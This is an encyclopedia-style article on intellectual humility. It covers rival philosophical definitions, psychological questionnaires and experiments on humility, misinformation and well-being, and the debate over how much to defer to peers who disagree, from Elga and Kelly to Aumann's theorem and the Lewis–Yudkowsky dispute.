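# Intellectual humility and the dispute over epistemic modesty

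## What is intellectual humility?

Intellectual humility is the disposition to notice and own the limits of one's knowledge and reasoning. Philosophers study it as a character trait, usually a virtue, while psychologists try to measure how much of it different people have. Krumrei-Mancuso (2025), in *Intellectual Humility*, dates the term's use to the 2010s. Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, reviewed definitions from philosophy and psychology and found no consensus.

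Intellectual humility is a trait, but the term is also often used for epistemic modesty, a rule for forming beliefs that gives one's own opinion no more weight than that of any equally reliable person. A person can have the trait and reject the rule, or follow the rule without having the trait.

### Mary and the book she has not read

In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) use a case from Leah Hager Cohen's book *I Don't Know* to show the kind of behaviour a definition of intellectual humility has to explain. Mary, who is clever and well read, is in a conversation when somebody mentions an author as if everyone present knows his work. Many people would narrow their eyes and nod, but Mary says that she has never heard of him.

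Intellectual humility concerns what a person knows, so it is narrower than humility in general. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2021), in *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity*, describe general humility as also covering broken promises, a missing sense of humour, terrible cooking and cowardice. Someone can therefore be humble about what they have read but arrogant about other things, such as their driving.

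Mary has not shown open-mindedness either, which involves caring about alternative views and giving them a hearing. She has only reported a gap in her knowledge. Intellectual humility and open-mindedness often occur together, but Whitcomb and colleagues hold that either can exist without the other. Humility also differs from low confidence. Mary is quite certain that she does not know this author, and she may be just as certain of her opinions about the authors she does know.

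Suppose that Mary has read the book after all and thinks its main argument fails. Her credence that it fails, meaning her degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, is 0.8. Her friend's is 0.4, and the friend is her epistemic peer, someone as likely as she is to be right about the question. Under epistemic modesty, Mary may not favour 0.8 merely because it is hers, and the simplest way to comply is for both of them to move to 0.6. Whether peers should do this is a separate, long-running dispute, and Mary's readiness to admit ignorance does not settle it. She could own all her limitations and still conclude that she read more carefully than her friend this time, while someone who always averaged credences with peers could still look down on them.

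The ordinary words "modesty" and "humility" don't help to distinguish the trait from the rule. Many philosophers use them interchangeably, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018), and those who distinguish them disagree about how. Some say that humility involves underrating oneself and modesty does not, while Julia Driver says the reverse.

### Owning one's limitations

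Whitcomb and colleagues define intellectual humility as "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". These limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes such as forgetting an appointment, unreliable faculties such as a bad memory, skills one never acquired, and flaws of intellectual character such as a habit of jumping to conclusions.

Being attentive to a limitation means being disposed to have it come to mind when the situation calls for it. The awareness can be implicit, and the disposition is inactive most of the time. For example, a man with a poor memory for faces doesn't need to dwell on it, as long as it occurs to him before he identifies someone in a police line-up.

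Attentiveness is not enough, because people can see a limitation clearly and respond to it badly. Owning is the name for responding well, and it has four sides:

- **Cognitive:** believing that one has the limitation, and tracing its bad results back to it. An associate dean who knows that he is hopeless with budgets, overspends, and then blames his staff or the recession fails at this.
- **Behavioural:** admitting the limitation and acting accordingly. Someone who knows that she misjudges people's ages, yet insists on her guesses whenever the subject comes up, has not owned the problem.
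- **Motivational:** caring about it. A student who cheerfully agrees that elementary logic defeats him, and sees no reason to do anything about it, is aware of a limitation he does not own.
- **Emotional:** feeling regret or dismay without hostility. One philosopher laughs off his loose arguments as a charming quirk; another person bristles at every correction, however kindly a colleague offers it. Both fall short.

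None of this requires being able to remove the limitation. A young person might reasonably try to overcome a weakness that an old and frail person should accept.

"Proper" here means that the response fits the situation and is neither too weak nor too strong. Paying too little attention to one's limitations, or responding too weakly to them, is a form of arrogance. Too much attention or too strong a response is intellectual servility, in which a person dwells on limitations, exaggerates them, blames them for everything that goes wrong and feels overwhelmed by them. Whitcomb and colleagues apply the same scheme to strengths, where the right stance is proper pride.

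| Attention and owning | Toward one's strengths | Toward one's limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Too much | Arrogance | Servility |
| The right amount | Proper pride | Humility |
| Too little | Servility | Arrogance |

Arrogance and servility can each arise in two ways. *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility* (Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues, 2018) presents a questionnaire based on this account.

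A person can be intellectually humble without being virtuous. A greedy manager whose company rewards humility might train himself into all the right dispositions to get promoted. In 2015, Whitcomb and colleagues accepted that such a manager is humble but argued that his humility is not an intellectual virtue, because it is not motivated by an appropriate desire for truth, knowledge or understanding.

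By 2021 they had shifted the boundary between the trait and the virtue. The trait is now attending to and owning one's limitations, whether or not one does so appropriately. The virtue also requires a good motive and good judgement about when, how and toward whom to do so. A person can therefore be humble to a fault. This change removes an awkward implication of the 2015 wording, that someone who obsesses over her failings is not humble enough and must think about them less to become humbler. On the 2021 wording, she has too much of the trait and lacks the virtue.

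### Three rival definitions

Robert Roberts and Jay Wood explain intellectual humility in terms of status. In their 2007 book *Intellectual Virtues*, they describe humility as "a striking or unusual unconcern for social importance", a phrase that Alfano and colleagues quote. The intellectually humble person cares unusually little about the self-importance that comes with a reputation for talent, particularly where interest in knowledge itself has displaced that concern. She also makes no unwarranted claims to special treatment on the basis of being cleverer than others. This account fits Mary well, since the people who nod do so to look well read.

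Whitcomb and colleagues give two counterexamples to the view that intellectual humility is low concern for status. Professor P loves philosophy so much that he never thinks about status, but he lacks humility because he covers up or explains away the mistakes others find in his work. The second example is a woman in a male-dominated profession that marginalises anyone without standing. She fully owns her limitations, so she is humble, but she cares about her status because she and her family depend on it.

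Church (2016), in *The Doxastic Account of Intellectual Humility*, adds that a person can care too little about status. His example is Paul, a distinguished dermatologist so unconcerned with status that he treats the opinion of Saul, an incompetent and hostile student, as equal to his own when they examine a suspicious mole. Paul seems too humble, which is hard to say if humility is merely the opposite of arrogance. Church then imagines Saul alone on an island, where there is no status to care about, and asks whether this makes him humble. This second example is less convincing, since a castaway can still crave admiration. Church replies that we can imagine Saul as isolated as we like, with no earlier company to impress.

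Allan Hazlett defines intellectual humility as a disposition to adopt proper higher-order epistemic attitudes and avoid improper ones, in the right way and in the right situations. A higher-order epistemic attitude is an attitude toward the standing of one's own belief, such as the judgement that one's view on a tax is reasonable. Arrogant people overestimate the standing of their beliefs, and servile people underestimate it.

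Alfano and colleagues illustrate the view with two equally well-informed people in January 2016, one predicting that Donald Trump will become president and the other that Hillary Clinton will. The second can respond humbly without changing her forecast, as long as she thinks hers is not the only reasonable position.

Richard Feldman argued that anyone who suspends judgement about whether a belief is reasonable ought to suspend the belief too. Hazlett rejects this principle in *Higher-Order Epistemic Attitudes and Intellectual Humility*. Keeping a belief while reasonably thinking it unreasonable does look like a mistake, but Hazlett argues that in some situations a person can reasonably hold a belief while being only unsure whether it is reasonable. If he is right, disagreement may call for humility about whether a belief is reasonable without requiring anyone to give it up.

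But someone can have proper attitudes of this kind and still behave terribly. A man might correctly judge that his opinions about current affairs are worthless, yet keep voicing them at dinner and become hostile when anyone asks for a source. Whitcomb and colleagues conclude from this that Hazlett has described a consequence of humility and left out the rest.

Ian Church's own definition also concerns beliefs, and he reaches it by repairing simpler versions. He begins with the idea that humble people value their beliefs as they ought. He then considers Tim, a hypochondriac who cannot shake the belief that his headache is an aneurysm, although he knows that the scans were clear and that he has no good reason for it. Tim holds this belief firmly but is not arrogant, so valuing a belief must depend on how much support a person takes it to have, not on how firmly they hold it. Church therefore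 revises the definition to refer to tracking that support, which people can do without deliberate reflection.

A final revision to the definition allows for innocent error. Aaron buys a phone because of excellent reviews, which the manufacturer's bots wrote. He overrates the evidence, but he is not at fault. Under the revised definition, humble people accurately track the "positive epistemic status" (a catch-all for evidence, justification and the like) that they could blamelessly take their own beliefs to have. Church and Barrett, in *Intellectual Humility*, adopt the same definition and place humility between arrogance and diffidence.

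Critics have told Church that his definition describes intellectual honesty, accuracy, or good believing in general, rather than humility. He answers that they cannot agree on which virtue he has mistaken for humility, and that there is no settled definition for him to violate. This defends his right to propose the definition, but it does little to show that being well calibrated is the same as being humble.

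### An expert who parades her strengths

*Intellectual Humility in Interdisciplinary Projects* (Battaly, Whitcomb and colleagues, 2019) explains that philosophers test definitions on unlikely people because they want to know what a thing is, and a single possible case can separate that from whatever usually accompanies it.

An eminent statistician might say at once when a question is beyond her, thank people who find errors in her papers and publish corrections. She might also be convinced that she is the best statistician in the country, when she is perhaps the twentieth best, and say so at every seminar.

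For Roberts and Wood, whether a person who boasts is humble depends on why she does it. If she wants admiration, she is vain and so not humble. If she enjoys contemplating her gifts and does not care who is impressed, their account of humility as low concern for status gives no obvious reason to fault her.

Hazlett's and Church's definitions both assess humility one belief at a time. If someone makes speeches in a seminar about being the best in the country, and has far less support for that belief than she thinks, she is arrogant about it by both definitions. She may still judge perfectly what she does not know. But the boasting itself does not count against her under either definition. If she really were the best, she could give the same speeches without being arrogant in either sense. Church might accept this, because he doubts that social conduct is essential to humility. He thinks a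 socially oblivious person could strike everyone as an arrogant jerk without being one.

On the limitations-owning account, someone who owns her limitations but makes too much of her strengths appears to be both humble and arrogant. Whitcomb and colleagues raise this problem and answer that it could not arise in a person whose beliefs, desires and feelings were fully consistent. For example, having a better memory than 95 per cent of people is a strength, but it also entails a limitation, since about 5 per cent remember better. A fully consistent person who took the right stance toward either would take it toward both. Real people are not fully consistent, so they can be humble and arrogant at once.

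Church objects that Whitcomb and colleagues' account lets a person be both humble and arrogant in the same domain. He allows that someone can be humble about astrophysics and arrogant about basketball. But if you tell someone that Christopher is a kind and humble man and that she should watch out because he is an arrogant jerk, she will think you have contradicted yourself, not that Christopher is less than fully rational. Church adds that the account also lets a person be humble and servile together, by owning her limitations while failing to attend to the strengths that go with them. Requiring consistent beliefs is less help against this second objection. Whitcomb and colleagues stipulate that a fully rational person believes whatever follows from her beliefs, but a person can believe she has a strength without it coming to mind when she needs it.

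The objection is weaker in the statistician's case than it first seems. Nineteen statisticians are better than she is, and she has failed to notice this limitation. Overrating herself is therefore partly a lapse in humility by the account's own standard. The objection still applies to her boasting, and would even if she rated herself accurately.

One could rule that out by making the right stance toward strengths part of humility. Tanesini's *Intellectual Humility as Attitude* starts from two simpler traits, acceptance of one's limitations and modesty about one's successes, and the statistician plainly has more of one than the other. Whitcomb and colleagues considered widening humility to include owning one's strengths but rejected the idea, citing a student who stays silent in class because she wrongly thinks she has nothing to offer. On the wider definition, she would become humbler by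 being more impressed with herself. They prefer to say that she lacks proper pride. Keeping humility separate from proper pride fits poorly with how people would ordinarily describe Christopher, but it describes more exactly what is wrong with the statistician and with the student, who need opposite advice.

### How humble people treat others

The complaint extends beyond boasting. People expect the intellectually humble to be respectful and generous in discussion, not haughty or domineering. An account based on a person's stance toward her own limitations seems to leave all this out.

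In *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, Baehr (2022) defends the limitations-owning account, which he co-authored, in two ways. He argues that some of the qualities in question express virtues other than humility. For the rest, he argues that limitations-owning, properly described, is itself robustly interpersonal, and he ends with a broader notion of the limitations that humble people own. A possible illustration is a professor who habitually talks over students. The habit is a defect in an inquirer as well as bad manners, and owning it would mean treating the students differently.

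The two replies are in slight tension. As more kinds of conduct toward others count as intellectual limitations, fewer are left to assign to separate virtues such as generosity, and intellectual humility comes closer to humility in general. Still, the division is plausible in outline, since Mary's admission is humble whether or not she is also warm.

### Should anyone urge humility on the oppressed?

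When the women in a research laboratory heard that a colleague planned to study humility, they told him it was exactly what a white man needed more of, which implied that other people might need less. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote of devout Black people in the South who believed that God required them to wear their chains "with meekness and humility", and he called this belief a delusion. These examples raise the question of how humility can be a virtue if it is such bad advice for some people.

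Whitcomb and colleagues call this the puzzle of humility and disparity. A context of disparity is an encounter in which people differ greatly in social power, moral credentials or knowledge, and one side is in the right. One example is an enslaved person facing a slaveholder. Another, with far less at stake, is someone cornered by a flat-earther at a party.

Much of their answer is concession. They grant that in such encounters the people in the wrong need humility more than the people in the right, who should draw first on self-respect, self-trust, courage and pride. They also grant that changing laws and institutions may matter more than improving anyone's character. And they agree with Douglass about the trait, because an excess of it, which they call servility, can lead people to defer to a neo-Nazi or to stop resisting their oppressors. The philosopher Robin Dillon finds something close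 to sinister in praising humility for its usefulness to others. They reply that submissiveness and self-abasement are incompatible with the virtue.

They also claim that the virtue is useful to people who are in the right, and that it can both restrain and strengthen their ambition. It restrains ambition by steering people away from goals beyond their powers. The Black musician Daryl Davis, who has persuaded several members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it, does not expect to change a mind overnight, and compares the work to losing weight. Humility strengthens ambition in people who exaggerate their weaknesses and conclude that they cannot resist. It may also protect oppressed people from believing that they are inferior, because their evidence does not support that belief. Similar points hold for managing anger, accepting help and deciding to engage with an opponent. None of this requires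 people to reconsider the disputed question. Davis can own the limits of his persuasive powers without giving white supremacy a sympathetic hearing.

The solution depends heavily on the distinction between trait and virtue. If the virtue includes good judgement by definition, it will never give anyone a reason to defer to a slaveholder, but one could defend almost any trait that way. In practice, an underrated person who is told to be humbler will presumably attend more closely to her faults. This is the trait, but it may well be servility. Whitcomb and colleagues worry openly that their arguments could serve people who want to keep others down. Their own ranking suggests that she should work on pride and self-trust first.

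Another difficulty is that the definition of a context of disparity takes for granted who is right. A flat-earther also believes that he is right and that deferring to a physicist would be servile. The distinction between humility and servility is useful to someone who already knows which side she is on, but it doesn't help anyone find out.

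## Can intellectual humility be measured, and does it improve thinking?

Psychologists mostly measure intellectual humility by asking people to describe themselves. This is a problem because a flat-earther may sincerely describe himself as open to evidence.

Leary (2018), in *The Psychology of Intellectual Humility*, traces psychologists' interest in unjustified certainty to research on the authoritarian personality after the Second World War. Questionnaires about humility itself are much newer. Since the 2010s, researchers have produced more than a dozen measures, many of them independently, and researchers disagree about what the score should include.

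### Three questionnaires

Mark Leary's questionnaire, the General Intellectual Humility Scale, has six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". All six are about fallibility and openness to other views, not boasting, so the statistician who boasts about her strengths could score high. When Leary and colleagues tested the scale on about 200 people, scores had almost no correlation with narcissism (r = -0.04, where r runs from -1 to 1 and 0 means no correlation).

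Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse developed a broader measure, the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale. It has 22 statements in four parts: independence of intellect and ego, openness to revising one's viewpoint, respect for others' viewpoints, and lack of intellectual overconfidence. For example, agreeing that "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" lowers a person's score on the last part.

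Adding up different qualities can hide which ones a person lacks. Suppose Ana hears people out and changes her opinions when she has good reason to, but thinks her ideas are usually better than theirs and feels small when anyone disagrees with her about something she cares about. She scores 5 out of 5 for respect and openness and 2 for the other two parts. Ben doesn't rate his ideas above anyone's and disagreement doesn't bother him, but he won't listen or reconsider. He scores 2 for respect and openness and 5 for the other two parts. If the four parts count equally, both average 3.5, although they need quite different advice.

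Haggard and colleagues' limitations-owning scale also covers how people feel and act after noticing a weakness, and it accounts for servility as well as arrogance. Leary's scale has no point at which humility becomes excessive, so someone who doubts everything she thinks for no good reason could get full marks.

In 2022 Tenelle Porter and colleagues proposed that psychologists define intellectual humility by a "metacognitive core". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and the core consists of recognising the limits of one's knowledge and being aware that one is fallible. They treated humble behaviour and valuing other people's intellects as expressions of this core. Almost every definition already includes the core, and measuring it separately lets researchers test whether people who admit their fallibility also listen better, which they couldn't do with a score that combined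 the two.

The narrower definition does leave something out. The associate dean who blames his staff for his own overspending has at least part of the core, but philosophers who defend the limitations-owning account would say he lacks much of the trait.

### Do people know how humble they are?

Westbrook (2021), in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, raises the concern that people low in humility may not know it, which would make their self-reports inaccurate. Others may know but prefer to give a flattering answer. The evidence on flattery is mixed. Leary and colleagues found that scores on their scale were unrelated to a standard measure of socially desirable answering (r = 0.03), but other researchers have found a positive relation for questionnaires of this type.

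Agreement also counts as humility on all six statements in Leary's scale, so a person who agrees with everything scores as perfectly humble. Leary and colleagues tried writing reversed statements, such as one about rarely being wrong, but answers to these did not correlate well enough with answers to the rest. They concluded that the reversed statements measure stubbornness or defensiveness instead. Another possibility, less favorable to the scale, is that people find it easy to agree that they might be wrong in general.

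One way to check is to watch people argue. Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, had 303 people fill in the Comprehensive scale, then recorded them in 116 small-group debates about English university tuition fees. A planted participant resisted whatever the group was agreeing on. Linguists coded each person's speech. Speakers gained points for engaging with what others said, such as by saying "okay but", and lost points for words like "obviously" and for a high proportion of simple agreement, which the researchers treated as servility.

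The four parts of the questionnaire had almost no correlation with this score (between -0.07 and 0.05). Limited variation in the answers may partly explain this, since participants averaged about 4.2 out of 5 on both openness and respect, and most scored close to that average. But the other two parts, which averaged 3.1 and 3.4, predicted the score no better.

The questionnaire may still be useful, since a fifteen-minute debate with strangers is a small sample of anyone's behaviour and the coding scheme was new. Hanel and colleagues suggest that people who are confident of their openness may see little need to show it. But self-ratings also agree only modestly with ratings by people who know the person, and in some studies hardly at all. Mahjabin and Baten (2026) acknowledge in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* that there is no established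 behavioural test to settle the matter.

Porter and colleagues recommend asking people repeatedly about particular occasions, such as whether they looked for reasons they might be wrong during a recent disagreement. People can remember an event more easily than they can average their behavior over a lifetime. Repeated questions also pick up variation that a single score misses, since the same person can be humble with a friend one day and arrogant about politics the next.

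### Do humble people know when they are right?

If intellectual humility has a metacognitive core, people who score high on it should have good metacognitive ability, which means being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose two people each answer seven of ten questions correctly, with an average confidence of 80 per cent. One is 80 per cent confident in every answer, while the other averages 86 per cent on her right answers and 66 per cent on her wrong ones. The second has better metacognitive ability because her confidence helps her tell which of her answers are likely to be right.

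Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2023 that humility questionnaires do not predict this skill. If they are right, either the questionnaires fail to measure the central part of humility or the theory is wrong about what humility involves.

Fischer, Kause and Huff (2025), in *Intellectual humility links to metacognitive ability*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave 999 Americans summaries of four invented studies on renewable energy, had them choose between two interpretations of the evidence, and asked how confident they were. People who scored higher in humility chose correctly more often. Their confidence also tracked their accuracy more closely, even after the researchers controlled for their better performance. The humbler people were not less confident in general, which fits the earlier point that Mary can be humble and quite sure of herself.

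In *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight* (Prike, Holloway and Ecker, 2024), 246 participants judged whether each of 60 news headlines was true, and chose whether to report or withhold each judgement. People who scored higher on humility were better at distinguishing their correct judgements from their mistakes.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict with Costello. Both positive studies used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two things from their general tendency to answer one way. Fischer and colleagues argue that earlier work needed this separation because confidence, knowledge and metacognitive ability are correlated and easy to confuse. The subject may also matter, since people have opinions to defend about climate and the news, and a readiness to admit error might help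 more there than on neutral questions. To test that, researchers would need to give the same people a humility scale and both kinds of task. The positive results make a link plausible, but they don't show that a questionnaire score is a good guide to any one person's metacognitive ability.

### Humility and false beliefs

In *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity*, Bowes and Fazio (2024) pooled results from 54 samples, totalling 33,814 people, in a meta-analysis. People with higher humility scores believed slightly less misinformation (r = -0.15), with the scores accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in belief. The correlation was somewhat stronger for pseudoscience (-0.20) than for fake news (-0.12) or conspiracy theories (-0.11). Results varied so much that Bowes and Fazio expect some future studies to find a correlation in the opposite direction.

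Their correlation for behaviour is larger, at 0.30, but it mainly reflects how people said they behaved during the pandemic, because 47 of the 60 results behind it concern COVID-19 precautions such as distancing and handwashing. The correlation was about 0.14 for seeking out opposing information and 0.05 for general health practices, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Among the parts of the Comprehensive scale, lack of overconfidence and independence of ego had the strongest links to rejecting false claims, and respect for others' viewpoints had one of the weakest. This is a problem for the total score, because Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's own analysis suggests that the total mostly reflects respect and only weakly reflects lack of overconfidence.

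Prike and colleagues tested people on 60 headlines, half of them true, and found that those who scored higher on intellectual humility were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Higher scorers were also no more inclined to answer "false". This second result matters because a humble person could reject fake news merely by doubting everything. Someone who called all 60 headlines false would have caught every fake but been wrong about all 30 true ones.

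People high in intellectual humility may also be better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Leary and colleagues randomly gave 396 people either a strong or a weak magazine-style case for flossing their teeth. Among people who rarely flossed, those high in humility rated the strong case above the weak one, while those low in humility rated the two about the same. The difference was small and did not appear among regular flossers. Humility was also unrelated to how often people intended to floss in the following week. Because Leary and colleagues could not randomly assign humility, something else about humble people may explain the result.

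Most of these studies examine whether humble people hold fewer false beliefs. In *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024) asked whether humility helps people give up false beliefs they already have. For the first study, they screened 2,361 Americans and kept the roughly one quarter who did not reject the claim that common childhood vaccines can be unsafe for healthy children. After an attention check, 495 remained. These people filled in three humility scales, rated their beliefs about vaccines, and could then choose to click on up to five short pieces of pro-vaccine information. Afterwards they rated their beliefs again. A second study examined the belief that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged.

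In both studies, people with higher humility scores explored more of the opposing information, and those who explored more changed their minds more. But humility did not directly predict changing one's mind. The first study was large enough to detect a small effect, a shift of under two points on a 100-point belief scale for each extra point of humility, so chance is unlikely to explain the lack of a direct link. People chose how much to read, and those who clicked on every link may already have been wavering. Bowes and Fazio add that among these committed believers, higher humility scores were associated with more conspiracy belief.

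### Is it pleasant to be humble?

In *Metacognitive and Interpersonal Intellectual Humility Are Asymmetrically Associated with Well-Being*, Prinzing, Bowes and colleagues (2026) distinguished appreciating the limits of one's own knowledge from appreciating what other people know. Dolan (2026) reports in *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* that they surveyed 400 American adults and then followed 2,526 students at 14 colleges for two years.

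People who scored high on the interpersonal form, measured by statements such as "I am willing to learn from others", reported more meaning in life and less depression and anxiety. Those who scored high on the metacognitive form reported the reverse. The same held within individuals over time. Students were more anxious and depressed in periods when they questioned their own opinions more than usual.

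All of this rests on self-report and observation, and the causation could run either way. Prinzing and colleagues think it less likely that low mood produces the metacognitive form, but depressed people often doubt themselves. One statement in Leary's scale is about questioning one's own opinions because they could be wrong, and a person can agree with it out of humility or out of something closer to servility. If the scale doesn't separate the two, the finding may partly reflect the unhappiness of people who make too much of their limitations. The researchers did test whether well-being was highest at moderate levels of humility, and found that it wasn't.

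### Can people become humbler?

Only experiments that randomly assign people to a treatment can show that it raises humility, and their value depends on how the researchers measure humility.

Igor Grossmann and colleagues assigned people to keep a diary for a month, writing about their experiences either in the third person or from their usual point of view. The researchers coded accounts that people wrote before and after the month, and humility increased more in the third-person group. This is causal evidence that doesn't rely on people rating themselves, but it is based on how they write, which they had also been practising in the diaries.

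Hanel and colleagues' debates also included an experiment. Before the discussion, some groups wrote about their most important value, while others wrote about why they liked or disliked drinks such as tea and milk. Writing about values was meant to make people feel more secure in themselves and therefore less defensive. Those who did so later debated modestly more humbly, with about 61 per cent scoring above the average of those who wrote about drinks. The coders didn't know who had done which task, and nobody had told the participants to be humble, so this is fairly good evidence of a real change in how people talked. However, the exercise did not make them any better at distinguishing strong arguments about tuition fees from weak ones.

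In a well-known experiment on political opinions, researchers asked people to explain in detail how a policy works, and many then realised that they understood it less well than they had thought. They also took less extreme positions. When another team repeated the experiment, people again lowered their estimates of their own understanding, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Admitting ignorance and changing one's mind seem to be separate steps, as they were for Gollwitzer's participants.

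Mahjabin and Baten randomly assigned 400 American adults to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model for at least 12 minutes, either about intellectual humility or about an unrelated subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs. In the humility conversations, the chatbot explained the idea, had people apply it to situations, and then asked them to invent their own examples. The humility group's scores on Leary's scale rose by 0.19 points more than the comparison group's, on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same size two weeks later. About 15 per cent of the humility group improved by more than measurement error would explain, against about 5 per cent of the comparison group.

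The researchers call this effect moderate (g = 0.46), but that figure is the gain relative to how much individual scores changed during the study. Relative to the differences between people at the start, the gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

A larger difficulty is that the chatbot taught people that humility means knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views and revising beliefs on good evidence, and the questionnaire then asked whether they did these things. The experiment shows that the conversation caused people to give humbler answers. They may have become humbler, or they may have learned which answers a humble person gives and remembered them for two weeks.

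A study of an undergraduate philosophy course suggests that self-ratings can also understate humility. Students whose course began with a lesson on intellectual humility seemed humbler to their classmates by the end, but did not rate themselves as humbler. Perhaps they had become better at noticing their lapses. The researchers did not assign students at random, so the two classes may have differed from the start.

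### The Templeton Foundation

The John Templeton Foundation, an American philanthropic organisation, has funded several of the researchers named here. It gave Leary and his Duke University colleague Rick Hoyle a grant for the work that produced the General scale, paid for Gollwitzer and colleagues' research, and supported Krumrei-Mancuso through a programme called Applied Research on Intellectual Humility. It also hosts Leary's review on its website. Mahjabin and Baten used a start-up fund from their university.

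A funder that invites proposals on intellectual humility increases the amount of research on it and may attract people who already consider it a virtue. This is a reason to check for publication bias, which occurs when welcome results are published more easily than unwelcome ones. Bowes and Fazio found signs of it in the results on conspiracy beliefs and on behaviour, though both associations remained after correction. Gollwitzer and colleagues had Templeton's support but still reported that humility did not directly predict belief change, and suggested that other ways of fighting misinformation might work better. Reliance on self-report is a more serious weakness than the source of funding, and it affects independently funded studies just as much.

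## Should you trust your own judgement over that of your peers?

A person can admit that she might be wrong and still not know how to respond when someone equally capable disagrees with her. Philosophers give two main answers. Conciliationists think she should move her view considerably towards the other person's. Defenders of steadfastness think she may sometimes keep her view, or change it only slightly.

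### Splitting the bill

Christensen (2007) uses a restaurant bill to argue for conciliation in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends agree to add a 20 per cent tip and divide the total equally. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. These two have done this many times, and when they disagreed they were right equally often. Neither is especially tired tonight or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

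Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, explains what goes wrong if you favour your own judgement over a peer's. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose one of them gives herself a 70 per cent chance of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she will expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30, and she will conclude that she is the better judge. But she still doesn't know who won any race, and has only compared her friend's opinions with her own.

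Under Elga's "equal weight view", the probability you assign to being right should be the one you would have assigned before thinking the question through, allowing for the circumstances of the disagreement. If you think each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you can still favour your own answer, because you would have said in advance that anyone who got an absurd figure had probably made a mistake.

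Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people study the same evidence for a hypothesis. One correctly gives it a credence of 0.2, while the other misjudges the evidence and gives it 0.8. If both move to 0.5, the person who judged the evidence correctly changes their credence as much as the person who misjudged it. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but the two people hold 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to settle on 0.8. Kelly's alternative, the "total evidence view", takes account of both the original evidence and the two people's responses to it.

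Kelly is right that averaging two bad readings of the evidence doesn't produce a good one. But his view is hard to apply, because the person whose credence is 0.8 also thinks he has read the evidence correctly. If each favours whoever he thinks reasoned better, both may keep their original views. Elga's rule is for people who can't tell which of them has made the mistake.

Another defence of steadfastness is that both people may be reasonable. Kelly thinks the same evidence can support slightly different credences. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently, so that one gives a diagnosis 65 per cent and the other gives it 35. The treatment is excruciating. If the first doctor admits that her colleague's figure is as well supported as hers, she can hardly insist on the treatment just because 65 is her own number.

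### What Aumann proved

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that ideal Bayesians, people who revise their credences exactly as probability theory requires, must have equal credences on a question if two conditions hold. First, they must have common priors, meaning that they would believe the same thing given the same information. Second, their credences on the question must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. Econlib (2015) quotes Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson's explanation that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

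The theorem does not imply that people should average their probabilities. In an example from the software developer Hal Finney, two coins have both landed heads. You see one and I see the other, and we each report a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. You can now work out that I saw heads, because I would have said 0 if I had seen tails. I can work out the same about you, so we both move to 1.

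Real people have different priors and reason imperfectly. If two people still disagree after a full discussion, at least one condition of Aumann's theorem has failed, but the theorem doesn't show which person is wrong.

### Adam, Beatrice and the oak tree

In autumn 2017 the dispute intensified among rationalists, who discuss how to reason better on the website LessWrong, and in the overlapping community of effective altruists, who look for the ways of doing the most good. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* was online by 30 October. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was then posting a book one chapter at a time. His chapter "Against Modest Epistemology" followed in November, so Lewis was not replying to it, although he anticipated several of its arguments.

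Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they have told each other everything they know, Adam's credence that it is an oak is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows their credences and that they are equally reliable, but knows nothing about the tree. He has no reason to favour either peer, so he chooses 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since neither has a better reason than Oliver to think one of them is more likely to be right. Adam's 0.8 already includes his opinion about the leaves, so if he moves to 0.6 and then edges back up because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice.

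The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows what they gain. It is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Adam at 0.8 | Beatrice at 0.4 | Average of their scores | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tree is an oak | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| It is not an oak | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

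Either way, 0.6 scores 0.04 better than picking Adam or Beatrice at random. Whichever of them is closer to the truth does better still, but they can't tell in advance who that is.

Averaging suits peers who have shared all their evidence. Suppose instead that two peers start at a probability of 0.5, and each sees an independent piece of evidence that raises their own probability to 0.7. Each piece makes the odds 7 to 3. Because the pieces are independent, these odds multiply to 49 to 9, or a probability of about 0.84. Averaging would leave both peers at 0.7, as if the other had seen nothing. They can both move to 0.84 and still give each other equal weight.

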